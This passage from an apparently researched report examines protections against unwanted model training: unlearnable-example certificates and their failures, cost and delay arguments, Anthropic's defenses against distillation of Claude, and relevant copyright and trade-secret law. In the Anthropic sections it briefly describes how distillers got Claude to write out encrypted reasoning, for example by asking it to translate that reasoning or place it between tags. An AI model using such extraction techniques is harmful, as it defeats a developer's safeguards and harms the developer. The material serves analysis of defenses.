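Unlike a cloaked photograph, which still shows the person's face, a well-filtered model may contain very little about the missing subject. The trainer has to get that data from somewhere else, though a better training method can reduce how much is needed. O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining the data to be the main obstacle. They note that creating the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000, and that truly dangerous material would probably require rarer expertise. But they don't know how good a dataset has to be for fine-tuning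 to work, so a much cheaper one might be enough.

The obstacle disappears when the data is public, as it is for most viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to the most sensitive data as well as filtering it. They found that leaving some families of viruses out of the training data mainly affected a model's performance on those families, so a trainer probably couldn't make up for the missing data with other viral proteins. If the facts fit in a prompt, a trainer who has the right documents may not need to retrain the model.

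Developers also have an advantage over people who post photographs, because they can attack their own model before releasing it and estimate what relearning would cost. The estimate would be an upper limit, since a trainer might find a cheaper method, and it would fall as computing became cheaper. If someone else publishes an equally capable model without the safeguard, the trainer can use that one and avoid the cost of relearning.

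## Can a protection be proved to last?

So far, the evidence for every protection has come from tests. The designer tries some countermeasures, the protection holds, and later somebody finds a countermeasure that works. A proof could break this pattern by establishing a limit on what any trainer in a defined group can achieve, including trainers nobody has thought of. The proof's value depends on whether real trainers belong to that group.

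### A certificate for nearby networks

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, developed what they believe is the first guarantee for unlearnable examples. An ideal guarantee would bound the highest accuracy on clean pictures that any network could reach after any kind of training on the protected ones. They call this accuracy the true learnability of the data and say it is impossible to calculate. It would also be useless, because "any kind of training" includes a method that ignores the pictures and outputs the weights of a good classifier. A guarantee therefore has to restrict the trainer somehow.

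Wang, Xue and colleagues restrict their certificate to networks whose weights are near those of a surrogate trained on the protected pictures. Each network is made by shifting the surrogate's weights by a fixed amount, then adding a random number with standard deviation *σ* to each weight. The length of the shift (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) can be at most *η*. The certificate gives an upper limit on accuracy on clean test pictures that holds for at least a share *q* of these networks, whatever the shift. They set *q* to 0.9, so up to one network in ten may do better.

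The method is a form of randomized smoothing, which researchers had already used to prove that finished classifiers resist small changes to their inputs. Here the random noise goes into the weights:

1. Train the surrogate on the protected pictures.
2. Make 1,000 copies, each with fresh random noise of standard deviation *σ* on every weight.
3. Measure each copy's accuracy on clean test pictures and sort the results.
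4. Compute *q̄* = Φ( Φ⁻¹(*q*) + *η*/*σ* ), where Φ(*z*) is again the share of a standard bell curve below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.
5. Find the accuracy that a share *q̄* of the copies don't exceed, with an allowance for sampling error.

The protector samples only around *θ̂*, but the result covers every centre within a distance *η* of it. This is because moving a bell-shaped cloud of points by *η* changes the share of the cloud in any region by a limited amount, which depends on *η*/*σ*. With *q* = 0.9, *σ* = 0.8 and *η* = 1, *q̄* is 0.994. So if 99.4% of the networks around the surrogate have an accuracy of at most 13%, so do at least 90% of those around any centre within a distance of 1. With 1,000 copies and 99% confidence, the certified figure is the second-highest accuracy in the sample.

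Wang, Xue and colleagues also designed noise to keep certified accuracy low. They used the min-min procedure with one pattern per class, but averaged the loss over random changes to the surrogate's weights. This took about 40 hours on one GPU. For CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy rose from 10.7% at a radius of 0.1 to 13.4% at a radius of 1. For CIFAR-100 and 100 classes of ImageNet, it stayed below 2%, compared with 1% for random guessing.

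The radius is hard to extend. With 1,000 copies, the formula gives no result beyond about 1.3*σ*. A radius of 2*σ* would take about 9,000 copies, and 3*σ* about half a million. The protector can also increase *σ*, but networks with very noisy weights perform badly whatever they have learned, so a low score then reveals little about the data. Wang, Xue and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and reduce the problem by training their surrogate to tolerate noise in its weights.

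### Trainers outside the certificate

Training looks for a useful direction in which to move a network's weights, whereas almost all random moves go in useless directions. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 to each one moves the network a total distance of about 0.8 × √11,000,000, or 2,650. Wang, Xue and colleagues took a network trained in the ordinary way on their protected pictures and fine-tuned it on a clean 20% of CIFAR-10, which raised its accuracy from 12% to 72%. They found that a trainer could recover most of the accuracy within a distance of 1.

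The surrogate itself was much harder to repair. Even fine-tuning it on the test pictures, which gives the best possible result, raised its accuracy to only 15%. The certificate therefore seems to describe networks close to the surrogate fairly well, but an ordinary trainer's network is not close to it.

Wang, Xue and colleagues argue that ordinary training produces networks inside the certified set. They trained ten ResNet-18s from different starting points and found that corresponding weights typically differed by about 0.01, far less than the random noise. But over 11 million weights, that adds up to a distance of about 33, while the largest certified radius is 1. A bell curve gives every possible network some probability, so in a loose sense the set contains them all, but the guarantee covers only 90% of random draws, and the networks that training finds could all be in the other 10%.

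The same paper reports what happened with other training methods on CIFAR-10. MixUp blends pairs of training pictures, and Fast AutoAugment applies an automatically chosen mix of alterations:

| Measure | Noise designed for the certificate | Error-minimizing noise | Clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy, radius 1 | 13.4% | 14.3% | Not reported |
| Ordinary training | 10.6% | 11.9% | 94.9% |
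| MixUp | 24.7% | 17.8% | 95.2% |
| Fast AutoAugment | 35.3% | 22.7% | 95.1% |
| Fine-tuning on a clean 20% | 72.4% | 78.6% | Not applicable |
| Adversarial training | 85.0% | 85.1% | 85.0% |

Adversarial training removed the noise's whole effect, whether or not the noise was certified. The certified figures for the new and old noise are also nearly the same. The 14.3% for error-minimizing noise includes a 0.9-point adjustment for differences between the surrogates, and without that adjustment the two figures are equal. A low certificate is therefore poor evidence that a protection will withstand a countermeasure.

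A certificate for ResNet-18's weights doesn't apply to other kinds of network, so a trainer can leave the certified set just by choosing one. In *SoK*, a review of ways to keep knowledge out of models, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100 pictures carrying the certified noise. It reached 24% accuracy, compared with 2.5% for ResNet-18 and 46% for the same transformer on clean pictures. *SoK*, which shares two authors with the original paper, acknowledges that certified figures may be far below what a trainer can achieve and that nothing steers a trainer's model into the certified set.

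A guarantee is more realistic when the trainer cooperates. Zhang, Xia and colleagues extend the certificate to companies that have agreed to remove data from a trained model by a prescribed method. The method provably leaves the model statistically similar to one retrained without the data. A bound computed for one model treated this way then also holds for others, with a probability that depends on how often retraining ends within the certified radius. That could help enforce a deletion order, but someone who scrapes pictures in secret won't follow the prescribed method.

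### Raising the lowest possible error

The Bayes error of a kind of data is the lowest error rate any classifier could reach on it, even with unlimited examples. If 70% of the pictures that look exactly like a given one are cats and 30% are dogs, the best answer is "cat", and it will be wrong 30% of the time. Averaging over all pictures *x* gives

Bayes error = average over *x* of [ 1 − max over *c* of *p*(*y* = *c* | *x*) ]

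where *p*(*y* = *c* | *x*) is the probability that a picture *x* belongs to class *c*. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, propose perturbing pictures to raise this value. They argue that the pictures then become harder to learn from whatever training method someone uses.

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the method estimates them from the training set. For each picture, it counts the labels of the other pictures, giving more weight to those with similar ResNet-18 features, and treats the most common label's share as the chance of a correct answer. It then adjusts the pixels in small steps to raise the estimated error, keeping every change within 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the estimated error rose from 5.7% to 24.5%.

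The paper proves that the estimate approaches the true Bayes error as the number of examples grows, and that with small enough steps the procedure never leaves the estimate lower than it started. Neither result sets an upper limit on the accuracy a trainer can reach. The second result would hold even if the estimate didn't rise, so the paper measured the rise to 24.5% but did not prove it. The first result has an error term proportional to 1/(√*n* · *s*^(*d*/2)), where *n* is the number of examples, *d* the number of features and *s* the width of the similarity measure. ResNet-18 usually gives 512 features, so with *s* = 0.5, making that term small could take more than 10¹⁵⁰ pictures.

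Using features is also a problem because computing them from a picture can lose information but can't add any. The Bayes error for the features is therefore at least as high as for the pictures themselves. Another network might still separate pictures that ResNet-18 confuses.

The Bayes error of the training pictures is also the wrong quantity to bound, because the protector cares about accuracy on clean pictures. Suppose a random 20% of a set of cat and dog photographs are given the wrong label. No classifier can predict those labels with less than 20% error, but the best one still classifies every clean photograph correctly. Error-minimizing noise makes the training labels easier to predict, yet accuracy on clean pictures drops sharply.

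The method does work as an ordinary protection. Five kinds of network trained on fully protected CIFAR-10 reached between 18% and 31% accuracy, with ResNet-18 at 28%. Adversarial training raised accuracy to 74.5%. Zhang, Sun and colleagues describe this as 21.5% below training on the originals and call the model largely unusable. But they seem to be comparing it with ordinary training, which gives about 95%. Adversarial training on clean pictures reached 85% in Wang, Xue and colleagues' tests, so the noise may account for only about ten points of the drop. Zhang, Sun and colleagues didn't test the method against compression or purification.

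### Trainers who also have clean pictures

A guarantee about protected pictures could limit only what those pictures add to a model, not what a trainer learns from clean ones. That limit may matter little to a trainer with enough clean data. In Wang, Xue and colleagues' fine-tuning test, using a clean fifth of CIFAR-10 to repair a network spoiled by protected pictures gave 72% accuracy. Huang and colleagues had reached 84% by training on a clean fifth alone, so someone with that much clean data would do better to discard the protected pictures.

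Zhang, Sun and colleagues try to make protected pictures lower a model's accuracy when they are mixed with clean ones. Training on a clean half of CIFAR-10 alone gave 91% accuracy. Adding the other half with error-minimizing noise raised accuracy to 92.5%, but adding it with their noise lowered accuracy to 70%. Their proof also covers mixtures, though again it shows only that the estimated Bayes error doesn't fall.

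A trainer who knows which pictures are clean can get back to 91% by dropping the rest. Otherwise, the trainer could train with and without each source of pictures and compare the results on a few hundred trusted ones, where a loss of 20 points would be easy to notice. The protected pictures would then go unused, which may be all their owner wanted, but the trainer would still have a good model.

### The argument from usefulness

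There is a general reason to doubt that any proof could cover all trainers. Huang and colleagues required that their noise leave pictures fit for normal use, and distinguished this from protecting privacy by hiding information. Most other protectors want the same, which leads to a simple argument:

1. People can still recognise what a protected picture shows.
2. A person who studied labelled, protected photographs of unfamiliar birds could therefore learn to name the same birds in clean photographs.
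3. So at least one learner succeeds despite the perturbation, and no guarantee can hold against every learner.

The usual limit on noise supports the first step. If the noise moves each pixel value by at most eight steps, anyone who sees the protected picture can narrow each original value to at most 17 possibilities. Zhu and colleagues also found that information remained in the features networks compute from protected pictures. They estimated the mutual information between a network's features for clean and protected pictures at 0.71 with no protection and 0.50 with the most damaging noise. Such estimates are rough, but the value stayed well above zero. Linear classifiers trained on protected CIFAR-10 scored over 30% on clean pictures, compared with 10% for guessing.

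The argument needs only one learner that works, however expensive it is. Although a person isn't a computer program, a trainer can pay people to label other pictures or redraw the protected ones, and can use models that already recognise most everyday objects.

It doesn't show that such a learner is easy to obtain. A person looking at bird photographs already knows, from years of seeing, that feathers matter and faint grain doesn't. A network trained from scratch on protected pictures starts without this information. Both the bird and the noise predict the label, and nothing in the training set indicates which will still be there in a clean picture. In the earlier example with two features, deleting the second restored the classifier's accuracy, but nothing in the data indicated that it was the one to delete.

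The trainer therefore needs some knowledge from outside the protected set. That knowledge could be too detailed for anyone to obtain, but in the tests on unlearnable examples, trainers usually needed very little. For example, assuming that fine grain in a photograph doesn't matter is enough to justify JPEG compression.

The argument also doesn't establish how many protected pictures a learner would need. An artist may have posted only 20 works, and a method that requires thousands would not work on so few. Face cloaks failed despite this limit, because the trainer could train a model on cloaked pictures of other people.

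Finally, the argument covers only what people can perceive. A perturbation could destroy detail that viewers never notice but a model would have used. The argument also doesn't apply when the protector removes the content. A reasoning trace cut to two words no longer contains the reasoning, and the weights of a model trained on filtered data may never have contained the missing facts.

### Secret keys, limited computing and locked files

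Publishing a method but keeping its random details secret, as cryptographers do with keys, doesn't guarantee that the protection will last. Secrecy could help if each person's tool drew its own random perturbation, because a trainer who practised on other people's might not learn to ignore it. But CUDA's filters and the rules behind autoregressive noise are already random and can be kept secret, and COIN still recovered most of the accuracy lost to CUDA, as JPEG compression did for autoregressive noise. Both methods process the pictures so that the trainer doesn't need to know the secret filters or rules.

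A key is more useful for letting chosen people train on the data than for stopping everyone else. Zhang, Xia and colleagues mention LearnabilityLock, a 2022 method whose perturbation is reversible, and Wang, Xue and colleagues suggest giving legitimate users the noise so that they can subtract it. Stopping everyone else would require a proof that perturbations made with different keys share nothing a trainer could exploit, and nobody seems to have one for natural pictures. Even with such a proof, the argument from usefulness would still apply, because people can recognise the perturbed picture without the key.

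Another option is to promise protection only against trainers with limited computing power. Cryptography depends on promises like this. An encrypted file contains all the original information, but without the key nobody can extract it in a reasonable time, provided certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. Cryptographers can also construct labels that no practical program could learn to predict, but those labels look random to people as well. A person recognises a photograph in under a second, so recognition itself can't require enormous computation.

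A proof could in theory rely on the computing needed to learn to recognise things, which might still be a lot. But a trainer can avoid most of it by downloading a pretrained model, so the proof would have to account for the computing other people have already done and whatever they do after the pictures are online. This approach also still uses perturbations, and there seems to be no such proof for ordinary photographs.

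Encryption and secure hardware can offer much stronger guarantees because they don't have to let strangers use the material. Someone can send encrypted photographs to chosen friends, and a developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers or in hardware that runs the model without revealing them. These methods control who receives the material, whereas a perturbation tries to control what a recipient can learn from it.

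Encryption's guarantee ends when an authorised person opens the file, because they can photograph the screen and pass the copy on. An artist who wants the public to see a painting can't use encryption to keep it from people who train models, because they are part of the public. Similarly, a company that sells a model's answers can't use encryption to stop its customers from training on them, because the customers have to be able to read them.

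## What can a protection do even if it can be broken?

A protection that somebody will eventually break can still make copying slow or expensive. How much this helps depends on who the trainer is and how quickly the material loses its value.

### When removal costs more than the data is worth

Suppose a trainer wants *N* protected pictures. A removal tool costs *F* to build and *c* to run on each picture, and each picture is worth *v* more to the trainer than the best unprotected substitute. The protection deters the trainer if

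*F*/*N* + *c* > *v*

Suppose the tool costs $50,000 to build. The FLUX-based purifier described earlier took about a minute per picture, or about 7 cents if a GPU costs $4 an hour.

| Protected pictures | Building cost per picture | Running cost per picture | Total per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $2,500 | $0.07 | $2,500.07 |
| 10,000 | $5 | $0.07 | $5.07 |
| 1 million | $0.05 | $0.07 | $0.12 |
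| 10 million | $0.005 | $0.07 | $0.075 |

If each picture is worth 20 cents, the trainer breaks even at about 385,000 pictures. With fewer, it is cheaper to leave them out. A popular cloak is therefore a more attractive target than an obscure one, because each new user adds pictures that the same tool can make usable.

Once somebody publishes a tool that removes a protection, nobody else has to pay to build one. Someone who wants to imitate one artist from 20 works would then pay about $1.40 to run it. The running cost matters more to a company that scrapes the web, since processing a billion pictures for a minute each would cost about $67 million. But the company could run a cheap detector first and purify only the pictures it flags, or discard them. Cost probably deters trainers best when they don't much care about any particular picture.

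### When a delay is enough

A trainer can store protected material at very little cost until a better removal tool appears, so a delay hurts the trainer only if the material loses value in the meantime. If the value halves every *h* months and the protection holds for *t* months, the trainer loses a share 1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*) of the value. With a half-life of six months, a year of protection removes three quarters of the value. If a photograph can identify someone for ten years, a year of protection leaves nine years in which it can be used.

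A chatbot's answers seem to become outdated quickly. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developer MiniMax ran a campaign to copy the company's Claude models, and redirected nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. Holding back a new model's reasoning for even a few months could therefore be useful, although a rival with a much weaker model would still gain from older answers.

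### False confidence

Protections can also do harm by changing what people publish. Suppose each picture an artist posts has a 10% chance of being used in a model against the artist's wishes, and a cloak lowers that to 6%. If the artist posts 20 cloaked pictures instead of 10 uncloaked ones, the expected number of misused pictures rises from 1 to 1.2. The artist may still be better off, because posting brings in customers. But an artist who wrongly believes the chance is 1% may post pictures they would have kept private had they known it was 6%. The risk is greater with faces, since a recognition system may need only one usable photograph.

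There is little direct evidence of how people who use cloaks understand this risk. In the survey by Glaze's developers, most artists were willing to post cloaked art and many had been holding work back, so some would probably publish cloaked works they would otherwise have withheld. Their answers don't show whether they realised that a later method could remove the cloak from copies already downloaded.

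Download figures are hard to interpret too. People downloaded Fawkes about 340,000 more times between April 2021 and May 2022, although researchers published a successful attack on it in 2021. Some of these users may not have heard of the attack, while others may have decided that a weak cloak was better than none, which is an argument the Glaze team makes for its own tool. Nobody seems to have asked a large group of users which explanation applies to them.

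The same mistake could be more serious for a developer who publishes a model's weights. A company that overestimates its tamper-resistant safeguard might release a model it would otherwise have kept on its own servers, and it could never recall the copies.

### Anthropic's measures against copying

The best-documented deployment against copying protects a live service, Claude. Some organisations secretly collect Claude's answers on a large scale to train their own models, usually through networks of fake accounts. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that new measures have cut the data these "distillers" harvest by around 90% to 99%.

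Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges in these campaigns between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba. At their peak, the operators sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts.

The operators mainly wanted Claude's reasoning traces. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) explains that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning to customers, while Claude 4 models return a summary and an encrypted copy of the full trace. The customer's software sends the encrypted copy back with each new message so Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning.

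Distillers exploited this. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek, two other Chinese developers, saved the encrypted reasoning, started a new conversation and got Claude to write it out in full. Another laboratory tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

The company's response has several parts:

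- **Preserved thinking** checks that encrypted reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the service returns an error or, if the developer prefers, answers without the old reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* adds that on several recent models, only the account that created the reasoning, or one linked to it, can use it again.
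- **A two-stage classifier** blocks requests that try to extract reasoning. As 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports, these include requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language or write it between special tags.
- **Limits, charges and bans** make repeated attempts more expensive. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and since 24 September the company has charged for certain blocked requests. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of an attack.

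Anthropic also compared students trained on full and summarised reasoning traces. 许 reports that a student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, while one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%. This 8.6-point gap could be a large or small part of the benefit, depending on what the student could do before distillation. The gap might shrink with more training, since Javaheri and colleagues' students learned almost as much from expanded summaries after reinforcement learning.

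### What the measures cost, and what they leave

Legitimate customers bear some of the burden. Developers often rewrite earlier messages, for example to shorten a long conversation, and Anthropic says some will have to change their software. Those who drop the old reasoning may pay for many more output tokens. Customers already pay for the tokens Claude uses for reasoning, even when they don't receive the reasoning text, according to Anthropic's developer documentation.

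The classifier also blocks some legitimate requests. Its false-positive rate is below 0.1%, so a firm that sends a million legitimate requests could have up to 1,000 blocked, and might have to pay for those too. Anthropic gave up a meaningful amount of revenue by turning away distillers, who had been paying for trillions of tokens. 许 notes the company's point that doing nothing is easier for a developer, because distillers are paying customers.

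A reduction of 90% to 99% could still leave a distiller with a lot of data. If a 99% reduction applied equally to every kind of exchange, it would leave about 1.5 million exchanges from the Alibaba campaign, more than three times the 400,000 that Anthropic counted in a campaign by Xiaomi. Anthropic also says that its own student models gained significant abilities from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. However, the reduction is in reasoning tokens, so the remaining exchanges may be much less useful. The measurement also depends on Anthropic recognising who is distilling, so it could miss distillation that looks like ordinary use.

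Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic also acknowledges it hasn't yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get past all the new measures together, and doesn't know how long the results will last. The figures therefore show how the measures affected existing campaigns, which is a milder test than an adaptive trainer who has had months to study them.

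Some distillers will also turn to other sources. Anthropic says that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, gave up trying to copy the Fable model's cybersecurity skills and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. SenseTime bought transcripts from resellers who had recorded other people's conversations with Claude. Protection at one company can therefore make distillation harder without stopping it, unless other companies' models and resellers' transcripts also become harder to obtain.

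### Why a service can respond

A distiller has to keep asking for new answers, whereas someone training on a cloaked photograph already has the photograph. The company can watch the distiller's attempts, find the technique that worked, and change the service before the next request. When the laboratory tested 12,000 techniques, it gave the company an example of each to use in improving its classifier.

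Preserved thinking has already changed in this way. It first covered only API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, so anyone using an older account, or credentials stolen from an established customer, could avoid it. Anthropic extended it to all API accounts with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. People using older accounts can still edit the context on earlier models such as Opus 5.5, so distillers can still avoid the protection on those models.

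The company can only protect answers it hasn't yet given. It can't take back the full traces that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned, or those that distillers extracted before the new checks, and trainers can keep adapting their methods to that material. But if new models are much better, the old traces gradually matter less, and each update means rivals have to work with worse data for another period.

### The advisory on altered answers

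In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, advised AI companies to detect suspicious accounts, subtly change the answers those accounts receive, and share information with each other (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the changes could include shallower reasoning, a different but correct line of reasoning, or a different style.

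The agencies also say that distillers use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect countermeasures and switch automatically to another route when a company blocks them. This makes it hard to choose an alteration. A distiller could easily notice a large drop in quality by sending the same questions through several accounts and comparing the answers. A change subtle enough to escape notice may do little harm, as with Ngo and Chattopadhyay's odd styles, and a distiller who collects answers from several companies could dilute the effect.

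The advisory recommends changing answers without telling the account holder, because a warning would prompt a distiller to switch, but it says companies should inform safety researchers and outside evaluators. SecureWorld points out that companies may struggle to tell a distiller from a large business customer or someone running a benchmark, and that heavy users may now wonder whether they are getting worse answers.

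Silent changes could also affect people who have never opened an account with the company. Anthropic found that proxy services mix distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, and later that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their own users' questions to Claude. A person asking one of those services for medical advice could receive a deliberately less thorough answer.

How much protections can achieve depends on how important distillation is to the rivals. The agencies call it the "critical core" of the six Chinese companies' development. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that there is also strong evidence of distillation, but that it is far from the only factor. If she is right, even a perfect protection would leave much of the rivals' progress unaffected.

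### Could removing a cloak be illegal?

The law might make up for some of a breakable protection's technical weakness. Section 1201 of the US copyright statute forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. In 2000, a federal court in New York held that DVD encryption qualified as such a measure even though it was weak and a teenager had helped to break it.

A cloak fits this rule poorly. An access control has to require some information or process, applied with the owner's authority, before anyone can access the work. A password does this, but anyone can see and copy a cloaked painting without permission. An artist could argue that the cloak controls a model's access to the style, but copyright doesn't protect style as such.

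Section 1201 also covers measures that restrict acts reserved to the copyright owner, such as a system that prevents copying. A cloak might qualify if a court decided that training infringes one of the owner's rights and that the cloak restricts training. Even then, this part of the law forbids supplying circumvention tools, not using them. It applies to tools that are designed or marketed mainly for circumvention, or that have little other commercial purpose. It might cover a program sold to remove Glaze, but is unlikely to cover JPEG compression or a general image generator. A company that built a remover for its own use might not count as supplying one.

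If a court found that a company's training infringed copyright, proof that the company had detected and removed a cloak might help show that it acted wilfully, which can increase the damages.

Trade secret law may be more useful for protecting a model's answers. LawAI explains that a trade secret requires reasonable efforts to keep the information secret, which is hard to claim for ordinary answers that anyone with an account can get. It treats a model's full reasoning differently if the company doesn't publish it. Encrypting that reasoning and blocking attempts to extract it could therefore help the company in court, even after a distiller has got past both protections. Copyright is less promising here because US law protects only works with a human author.

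### What opt-out signals achieve

An opt-out signal such as a robots.txt file costs a site owner almost nothing and doesn't alter the work. It stops companies that choose to respect it from collecting the site's pages, but it doesn't affect copies that other people have posted elsewhere or that a company collected earlier. An artist whose work appears mostly on social media may not control the site's file.

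Under US law, a request not to train on a work doesn't by itself make training illegal, and courts still have to decide whether the use is fair. The European Union gives opt-outs more force. Its 2019 copyright directive lets companies mine works they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out, which for online material requires a machine-readable signal. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these opt-outs. An owner still has to discover that a company ignored the signal, which is difficult when developers publish little about their training data.
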